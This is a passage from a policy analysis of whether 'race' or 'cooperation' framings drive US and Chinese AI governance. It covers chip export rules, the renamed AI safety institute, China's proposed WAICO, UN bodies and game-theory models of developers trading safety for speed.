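The race framing has been used to justify both restricting H200 sales to China and allowing them. Restricting sales makes sense if the race is for capability, because Chinese laboratories are short of compute and the H200 has more than six times the raw processing speed of the H20. If the race is for customers, there is a case for allowing sales, since every H200 sold in China is a sale that Huawei loses. That case is weakened by Beijing's existing commitment to replacing Nvidia. American sales could only slow the replacement, and Chinese laboratories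 could use the chips in the meantime. Neither argument justifies the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

The rule of November 2026 closes a gap in the earlier controls: a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting computing time from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. That is enough for a fairly large business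 but far too little to train a frontier model in a competitive time. Data centres networked to work as one count together, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting its customers' work between buildings.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Unusually, the argument fits the policy closely, since renting chips helps a Chinese laboratory almost as much as owning them. The timing had other causes. The Commerce Department filed the rule on 16 November, the week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Officials were divided over sales of Nvidia's chips, and earlier that month Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to CNN reporting cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*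 (2026). Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinise the department closely.

In the same rule, the department formally abolished most of Biden's Diffusion Rule, which it had said in May 2025 "would have stifled American innovation". But it also brought back licence requirements for three groups of countries and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* had listed controls on South-East Asia as one possible replacement. A year and a half after the administration used the race to justify dropping a worldwide licensing system, its supporters used the same argument to defend a narrower one.

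### Pax Silica

Buyers can get around controls like these unless other countries help enforce them. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that coordinate the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. In mid-November 2026 ten countries signed its San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to the caption of a State Department photograph in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, the signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

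The United States, India and eight other nations signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task. A subheading in Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) places the agreement "amid competition with China". The official theme was economic security, and Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the supply chains as those for "super intelligence", a term the US administration uses broadly. The declaration creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Beijing still objected, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the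 group an "exclusive small circle".

An alliance of this kind follows from wanting to stay ahead, because no single country controls the whole supply chain. But the list of signatories only partly fits that purpose. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, though advanced chipmaking depends on both. Singapore signed, and within days American exporters needed licences to send it advanced chips. The US government evidently saw Singapore both as a partner in protecting the technology and as a place where it might leak. An alliance to secure supplies could also be useful without a race, for example after an earthquake or a war in the Gulf.

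### The renamed safety institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test models and write guidance on risk. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. He narrowed its work to demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and gave it new tasks, including assessing foreign models and securing American "dominance" of international AI standards.

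The race argument supports the new tasks. A government that worries about Chinese AI should test Chinese models, and that September CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It is much harder to see how the renaming or the narrower remit would speed up AI developers, because the old institute tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to block a release.

In practice the testing continued. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the testing institute early access to their models since 2024, and many of the other leading laboratories agreed in May 2026 to do the same. The think tank used this to argue that the country didn't need a new review system. But Trump's June order gave the director of the NSA the key decision of which models count as frontier models, in consultation with other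 officials.

### The argument of "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, offers a general explanation for much of this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. His argument runs in steps:

1. Officials and companies describe AI as a contest that decides national security.
2. If that is so, a month of extra speed is worth more than any risk that oversight could reduce in the same month. Rules start to look like a handicap, and leniency looks patriotic.
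3. Governments therefore put off regulation until they have won. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later".
4. Each government also avoids binding international limits, in case they restrain it more than its rival.
5. International agreements shrink to statements of principle. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed, Abiri finds only one binding commitment, which is to meet again. The G7's reporting scheme for advanced models is voluntary.

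The countries that make this sacrifice all end up more exposed to the same dangers, hence the title. Abiri argues that even for a country that only wants to win, the sacrifice makes sense only if its lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the gain in security outweighs the new risks from hasty deployment. He thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

On the first, he points to how quickly the gap between the two countries has closed. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. These figures probably exaggerate how much the gap has closed. People comparing two short answers may not notice a difference that would matter in a week-long programming task, and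 scores on older tests bunch together near the maximum. But the lead of several months that Chan estimated in April 2026 is still short.

Abiri stresses that a short lead is less worth sacrificing safety for, since rivals will soon catch up, but not that it is also easier to lose. A delay of a few months could erase it. Which point matters more depends on what the leading country could do with those months, and on whether AI that does its own research would make the lead last.

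His evidence on the second assumption is thinner. Companies report that well-designed rules help them, and he argues that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. But as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. That research is a poor guide to how licensing would affect a laboratory that releases a new model every few months. On security, he argues that deregulation weakens everyone's defences against cyberattacks and disinformation now, bioweapons later, and eventually AI that people can't control. This is the most persuasive part, because these threats could harm Americans even if China doesn't win the race.

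### Cases that cut the other way

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order ruled out mandatory licensing, US Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Abiri's account would not predict this. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

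Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways of getting round the models' safeguards, which it considered minor and common to other models. The most likely legal basis was a 2018 law on export controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department often uses that law to write privately to chip companies about particular customers, but had never used it so broadly. Two weeks after the letter, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations. The department withdrew its controls on Anthropic on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*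 (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks".

Critics used the race argument against these restrictions. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis company RANE, warns that they could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". The restrictions may also have had little to do with China. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the order came out of the administration's long feud with Anthropic, which had insisted on limiting the military's use of Claude. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

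The race framing did not stop Washington from interfering with two of the best American models, though it may have influenced how Washington interfered. Under a public licensing law, developers would know the criteria in advance and could challenge a refusal in court. Instead, they got an unpublished letter and a "voluntary framework" that officials reportedly finished in August and kept secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Abiri is right that the United States has avoided general rules to protect the public, but "deregulation" is the wrong word for what replaced them, because officials who had promised not to regulate kept considerable power over individual companies.

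Abiri also discusses China, which is a harder case for his argument. In 2023 Chinese regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI, dropping a general requirement for licences before launch and an accuracy requirement that no chatbot could have met. Abiri counts this as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. But he accepts that the regulators kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls because the Party cares more about ideological control than about speed.

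Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leading American developers under these rules. That supports Abiri's claim that regulation need not slow developers much, and weakens his claim that a race makes governments abandon regulation. However, the rules apply only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory can experiment freely before launch. An American rule that applied only at release might not slow developers much either.

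The last step of his argument, that racing leads to weak agreements, is plausible but hard to test. Large groups of countries often produce vague declarations on subjects where nobody is racing, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to binding limits on missiles during the Cold War.

### Which policies follow from the race

A policy follows from the race framing if someone would choose it in order to beat China and would have much less use for it if China dropped out of the race. Chip controls, including the 2026 limits on remote access, clearly meet this test, because without the race they would only cost American companies sales. Testing Chinese models also meets it, as does cooperating with allies to enforce the controls, although much of Pax Silica's work on supply chains would be worthwhile anyway.

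The race framing justifies selling H200 chips to China only if the race is for customers. Officials who defend the sales should say that this is the race they mean, because the same sales hurt the United States in a race for capability. The May postponement had only a small connection to speed. Cost and legal consistency are better arguments for preempting state AI laws than competition with China is, and supporters of preemption would want it even without the race. Renaming the AI Safety Institute had no visible effect on the race.

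Officials have used the race framing to promote some policies that it gives little reason for, and technology companies had asked for several of these. Restricting chips follows most clearly from the framing, but Nvidia has fought it harder than any of the other policies.

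## What kind of governance does the cooperation framing propose?

China's most ambitious proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November 2026, 38 countries had agreed to found it in Shanghai. Chinese officials also support two new UN bodies, training for poorer countries, shared open-source platforms and mutual recognition of safety tests. These proposals would give countries places to meet and ways to share technology. So far they impose almost no duties on governments or companies, and none would stop a developer from building a dangerous model.

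| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | What is binding | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Member governments | Not stated in the official announcements | The founding agreement, once in force, for countries that ratify it | 38 founding members; China has ratified |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | The UN, from existing resources | Nothing; the experts only advise | Experts appointed in February 2026 |
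| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, which discuss but don't legislate | The UN, from existing resources | Nothing | Meetings set for Geneva (July 2026) and New York (2027) |
| Training and technical aid | The donor, with each recipient | Mostly the donor | Political promises | Xi's five-year offer of July 2026 |
| Shared open-source platforms | Developers, who choose what to publish | Developers and hosting companies | Only the software licences | A Chinese plan encourages countries to build them |
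| Mutual recognition of safety tests | Governments that choose to take part | Nobody yet | Nothing | Proposal only |

### The organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That autumn, Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the APEC summit of Pacific Rim economies. Fudan University notes that this was the first time China's top leader had formally presented it at a leaders' summit.

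Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to create WAICO, an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). But Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, points out that WAICO is outside the UN system, so the General Assembly has no control over its work.

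The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. The United States is not one of them, so WAICO rules for frontier models would not cover the country that builds most of the best ones.

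Signing a treaty usually shows only that a government intends to join, and ratifying it binds the government. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's text of the decision. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported. WAICO therefore still existed mainly as an agreement.

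A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily presents the ratification, less than four months after the signing, as the fastest possible response to an urgent problem. The speed is less impressive because the host was approving its own proposal. The commentary's claim that developing countries are badly under-represented is better supported. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. A government that belongs to none of them may reasonably prefer a seat in a Chinese-led organisation to no seat anywhere.

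How much influence that seat gives a government depends on the voting rules. The Foreign Ministry's account of the signing omits these, along with the budget and the number of ratifications needed. African and Asian governments could outvote China if each member has one vote, but probably not if votes depend on financial contributions. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2016, China holds about 26 percent of the votes, and major decisions need 75 percent, so it can block them alone.

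WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of communications authorities in former Soviet states. None of these functions would let WAICO's staff enter a laboratory or hold back a model's release. As described so far, WAICO is more like a standards body with an aid programme than the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites.

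### The UN panel and dialogue

In resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month earlier, China had asked in its action plan for both to start work early.

The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Each year they are to summarise the evidence on AI's benefits and risks in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger without prescribing a response. Governments and other participants then discuss the report at the Dialogue. The experts can't require a company to hand over test results. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

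The model is roughly the UN's climate panel, which has shaped what governments believe about warming but cannot make them cut emissions. The United States opposed even an advisory body like this. When the General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, but it has also founded a separate organisation, WAICO. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. WAICO could build data centres and train engineers, which the UN bodies do not do. But if its members also agree technical rules among themselves and present them at the UN as already settled, the UN will matter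 less in governing AI.

### Training and open-source platforms

Training and technical aid are the most developed part of the Chinese offer and the part China controls most, because the donor decides what to teach, which equipment to install and which countries to start with. According to the Shanghai government, China's National Development and Reform Commission has published ten case studies of its AI cooperation abroad, its third collection in three years. The commission chose the cases, so they show what China is proud of. It would be more useful to know whether the recipients can still run their systems after the Chinese engineers leave.

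The open-source proposal is vaguer. In the 2025 action plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for cross-border developer communities, "secure, reliable" platforms, shared technical documentation and safety guidelines for open-source projects. It didn't say who would run the platforms or what a developer would have to publish.

Most sharing of this kind already happens on the American site Hugging Face, which people in mainland China have been unable to reach normally since 2023. A new international platform could fix that only if Beijing let its citizens use it freely, and the action plan contains no such promise.

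### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects on which the two countries might already agree. It compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, and 16 of the 44 came from companies. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each country says about AI at home.

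Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and picked out 430 passages. They labelled each by the risk or governance method it dealt with, using categories adapted from AGORA, a database of AI policies. Two of them then separately judged how much the two countries agreed on each subject, and discussed any differences between their judgments. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the passages agreed, and "moderate" if the passages agreed in part but differed in important ways.

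| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users kept in the dark about how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failures in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
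| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and compute; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement is strongest on things that nobody opposes, such as making systems reliable and consulting experts. It is weak on limiting compute, as one would expect when one country is restricting the other's access to chips.

The findings on dangerous capabilities are more useful because they show why mutual recognition of safety tests would be difficult. Under mutual recognition, a model that passed its tests in Beijing would not need to repeat them in Jakarta or Washington. In the American documents, officials wanted to know whether a model would make it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon than it already is with the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but classified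 the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents would do well on the Chinese test, but an American tester would want to know what the model could do if someone bypassed the refusal.

The two countries could still recognise each other's tests for ordinary product faults, and could also agree on shared tests for the dangerous subjects first. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the content of the tests converging, though slowly and with some reversals. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard, then removed the passage from a later draft.

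The study is dated because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and the American side draws heavily on Joe Biden's 2023 order, which has since been revoked. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this. They expected some American interests to outlast Biden, including setting standards and talking to China on a few serious matters, and they were right at least about the talks.

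Their recommendations divide the subjects among different groups:

- **Governments** would discuss how to test models for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI from criminals and terrorists.
- **Standards bodies** would deal with the reliability of commercial products and leave national security out of it.
- **Companies** would work on labelling AI-generated content, with Chinese firms joining an existing American-led coalition or a parallel one.
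- **Scholars** would compare newer ideas in unofficial meetings, such as registering models above a certain amount of compute.

This division is sensible because engineers can agree on how to label a fake photograph without revealing anyone's secrets. The first recommendation also closely matches what Scott Bessent proposed to Beijing in 2026.

A related proposal is for Washington and Beijing to write two lists, one of red lines that neither may cross while competing and one of areas where they will cooperate. With separate lists, a dispute over chips need not hold up joint work against criminal cyberattacks. But governments often suspend cooperation to show displeasure about something else. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States. The red lines pose another difficulty, because each country must be able to tell when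 the other has crossed one.

### Objections to open cooperation

China's action plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. To check what a laboratory is training, foreign experts would need to see its records or the inside of its data centres, and Beijing could cite that principle to refuse them access.

Sovereignty need not rule out inspections, though, because states can consent to them. China has accepted international inspectors at chemical sites since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. China is also not the only country likely to object. In 2001 the United States rejected planned inspections under the ban on biological weapons, partly because inspectors might learn American companies' commercial secrets. AI laboratories have the same worry, and theirs is probably greater, because a few pages of notes on how to train a model could be worth a great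 deal to a competitor.

None of the main Chinese texts includes a way to verify that a country keeps its commitments. In the action plan, the Foreign Ministry asked for risk tests, information sharing and traceable AI services, but named no inspector or penalty.

The best defense of the plan's lack of verification is that much of the plan doesn't need inspectors. A country that China promises a weather-warning system will notice if it doesn't arrive. Verification matters when a country could gain by secretly breaking a promise, such as a limit on training frontier models. Many agreements also begin without verification and add it later, and Western governments left it out of the Bletchley Declaration too. In Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists together asked for research on how to verify agreements.

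These replies work for aid and shared standards but not for the largest risks. A government that fears a race to superintelligence needs some confidence that its rival is holding back, which a general call for solidarity can't provide. If cooperation is meant to replace racing, not just accompany it, verification is the main thing missing from China's proposals.

**Governments can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights**, though they can close a training centre that turns out to have taught something dangerous. Open release also conflicts with another aim the two countries share, which is to prevent the theft of model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about such theft in documents from both, and a developer who publishes a dangerous model's weights gives would-be thieves the same access.

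Openness helps outsiders find faults, and it also lets any government test an open-weight model without asking permission or sending inspectors. Governments can't do this with models that a laboratory keeps to itself. But the advantage suggests a compromise, in which developers publish most models freely and hold back the few that fail an agreed test of dangerous abilities. That would require shared tests, which the two countries don't yet have, and a way to make developers run them before release.

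Whoever supplies the standards, data centres and training gains influence over the countries that use them. Caixin Global describes WAICO as evidence of Beijing's ambition to lead in both standards and infrastructure. A government will find it harder to vote against China on other matters if its staff learned on Chinese software and its records are stored in a Chinese-built data centre.

American officials are in a weak position to complain, since they seek the same influence for American technology. A country receiving help may benefit from having rival suppliers, because it can ask each for better terms. An international organisation could also reduce China's influence if its members had equal votes and could buy equipment from anyone. In the action plan, the Foreign Ministry supports established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where Chinese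 engineers must persuade people from other countries. One of the better early signs of what China wants from WAICO will be whether it strengthens those bodies or competes with them.

### Cooperation led by other countries

Western governments also describe AI as a subject for cooperation, though they usually invite different countries to take part. In 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. Unlike most Chinese proposals, it is legally binding for countries that ratify it, but governments can exempt their national security work. The United States also helped set up an international network of government AI testers that year, and its members have run trial tests together on the same models. These joint tests are close to the groundwork that mutual recognition would need, but China isn't a member of the network.

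The US and Chinese governments are each most enthusiastic about cooperation when they lead it. The United States led the Kyoto Vision on science in October 2026, although it had rejected global governance of AI at the UN a year earlier. The two positions are compatible because the country that leads an initiative has the most say over its subject and partners. China has much the same advantage in WAICO, which it proposed and hosts, and whose agreement it was the first to ratify.

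On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

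The Compact's main advantage is the membership of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and at least three other founding members of WAICO (Brazil, Indonesia and Russia). Most poor countries don't have their own seat, although the African Union has had one since 2023. The G20 is therefore a better place than WAICO to negotiate about frontier models, because the countries that build them are members, but a worse place to decide who gets access to AI.

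Britain would set the agenda as G20 president, but the G20 works by consensus, so either the US or China could weaken or block the text. The phrase "independent checks" goes further than anything in China's main texts, and it could mean anything from inspectors in data centres to companies hiring their own auditors. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may be asking other countries to accept checks that it has not yet written into its own law.

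## Is there evidence that framing changes behaviour?

There is some evidence, but little of it is direct. Game theory models show how race language could make AI developers less careful, provided it changes what they believe about their rivals. Text analyses show how often journalists and officials use race language. Only one experiment comes close to testing how it affects support for policies. In it, a nationalist message about staying ahead of China had no measurable effect, while a warning about war reduced support for military spending. The participants were ordinary Americans rather than officials or AI developers, whose behaviour matters most.

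### How words could feed a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, two states can frighten each other even if both want only to be safe. Suppose an American agency trains a model to find flaws in American software so that engineers can repair them. The same model could find flaws in Chinese software, and officials in Beijing can't inspect it, so they have to guess its purpose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on this problem, which is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

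Official language is one of the few clues that Beijing has. If American officials describe the model as part of a race for dominance, Beijing has more reason to suspect hostile intent. Chinese officials may not believe them if they call it a repair tool, because a government planning an attack would say the same. Race language may therefore do more to alarm a rival than cooperative language does to reassure one. Rendall and colleagues rely on this kind of reasoning when they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one, not on data about how Chinese leaders have reacted to American speeches.

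### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

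In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Scott Bessent's remark that if China won "there is no day after tomorrow" suggests an *e* close to 1. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" suggests an *e* above 1, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues mention but leave out of the model.

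Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level. Each then has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε, and weighs two effects:

- **The gain.** The cut matters only when the race would have been almost a tie, and it raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because the team replaces a rival's success (worth 1 − *e*) with its own (worth 1), and either AI works only with probability *s*.
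- **The loss.** The team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*. In that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε for nothing, at a cost of ε/*n*.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *s* × *e*/μ = 1/*n*. Solving for *s* gives μ/(*n* × *e*). Safety can't exceed 1, so the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, is the smaller of 1 and μ/(*n* × *e*).

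With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Both teams would prefer to agree on complete safety, because each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. If *e* falls to 0.6, safety rises to about 0.83 and the chance of disaster drops to about 17 percent. At *e* = 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and there is no risk of disaster.

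Race language could matter by raising *e*. An official who hears for years that a Chinese lead would be the end of freedom may come to see a safe Chinese AI as nearly as bad as a disaster, and accept more risk to prevent a Chinese lead. The effect would depend on the starting value of *e*. In the two-team example, raising *e* from 0.3 to 0.5 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 17 percentage points of risk.

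But Armstrong and colleagues did not study language. Enmity, *e*, is a number they put into the model, and they don't explain where it comes from. They plausibly suggest that trust, shared technology, joint projects and common aims could lower it, but the equations would be the same even if what people said had no effect on it.

The result also depends heavily on how much the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues worked out two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1.

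| Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case but removes it only in the first. American and Chinese developers are probably closer to the other two cases, since they can test many of each other's models. When all capabilities are known, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A small lead is then as dangerous as strong enmity. Race language often describes the rival as both dangerous and close behind, and a leader who believed either claim could become less careful.

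More competitors usually increase the risk too. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 80 percent when *e* = 1, and *e* would have to fall to 0.2 before all five chose complete safety. In reality, several companies compete within each country, so much of the competitive pressure would remain even if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

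Abraham and colleagues think the older model leaves out why countries invest in AI at all. In their game, two countries choose at the same time between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

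Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. If *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is 2, a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, and the game becomes a coordination game, much like the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*.

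In both versions, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. The rival will impose the shared cost either way, so caution would only reduce the country's chance of being first. A mistaken belief that the other side is racing is therefore enough to start a race that both countries would have preferred to avoid. This depends on *c* being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second racer made a disaster more likely, holding back alone could sometimes be worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that might alter their results.

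Race language can affect behaviour in more ways in this model than in the older one. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies a large difference between *A* and *B*. JD Vance's dismissal of "hand-wringing about safety" implies a low *c*. The expected date of AGI also has an effect. In a version with repeated rounds, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. With the figures above and *c* = 1, if both countries see a 90 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, they can both hold back if doing so earns each 0.02 more per round than sprinting alone. If they see only a 20 percent chance that it won't arrive, the difference has to be 0.8. So a leader who comes to believe that AGI is imminent has more reason to race, even if the leader's opinion of China stays the same.

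Abraham and colleagues conclude that the American-Chinese contest depends on the two countries' "shared perceptions of risk and reward". But they assumed that these perceptions were shared, by giving both countries the same information and beliefs from the start. They also acknowledge that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about developing it first, which would give the two countries different payoffs.

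*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes another RAND game, in which both countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated play worsens the rivalry in Root's game, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can help sustain cooperation. Both papers identify shared catastrophic risks as a possible reason to cooperate. The results differ because they depend on each model's assumptions, and neither model is evidence of how real officials respond to words.

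### Counting race language

*Mainframes*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown's CSET, was an early attempt to measure race language in the news. The researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition" frame, which covered any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including companies. The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

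The researchers also noted why each writer used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world. A smaller but growing share used it to call for change or to criticise the frame itself. In the United States, those calling for change came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. This part of the study is more useful than the totals, because the totals also count articles that attack the idea of an arms race.

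A year later, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 (*Contending Frames*, 2021). They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and 1,702 uses of the competition frame. In 2020, this frame was as common as their other three combined (killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush). But it appeared in only 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles, and more than 95 percent of the articles used none of the four frames.

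These figures could be too low or too high. The search covered words such as "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "battle" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it would miss an article that discussed AI in one sentence and a race with China in the next. It would also count a battle between Google and Amazon. More than a fifth of the uses came from PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, and Google appeared more often than any other organisation in articles with the frame. The count therefore mixes commercial rivalry with rivalry between countries. The count also ends two years before ChatGPT's release.

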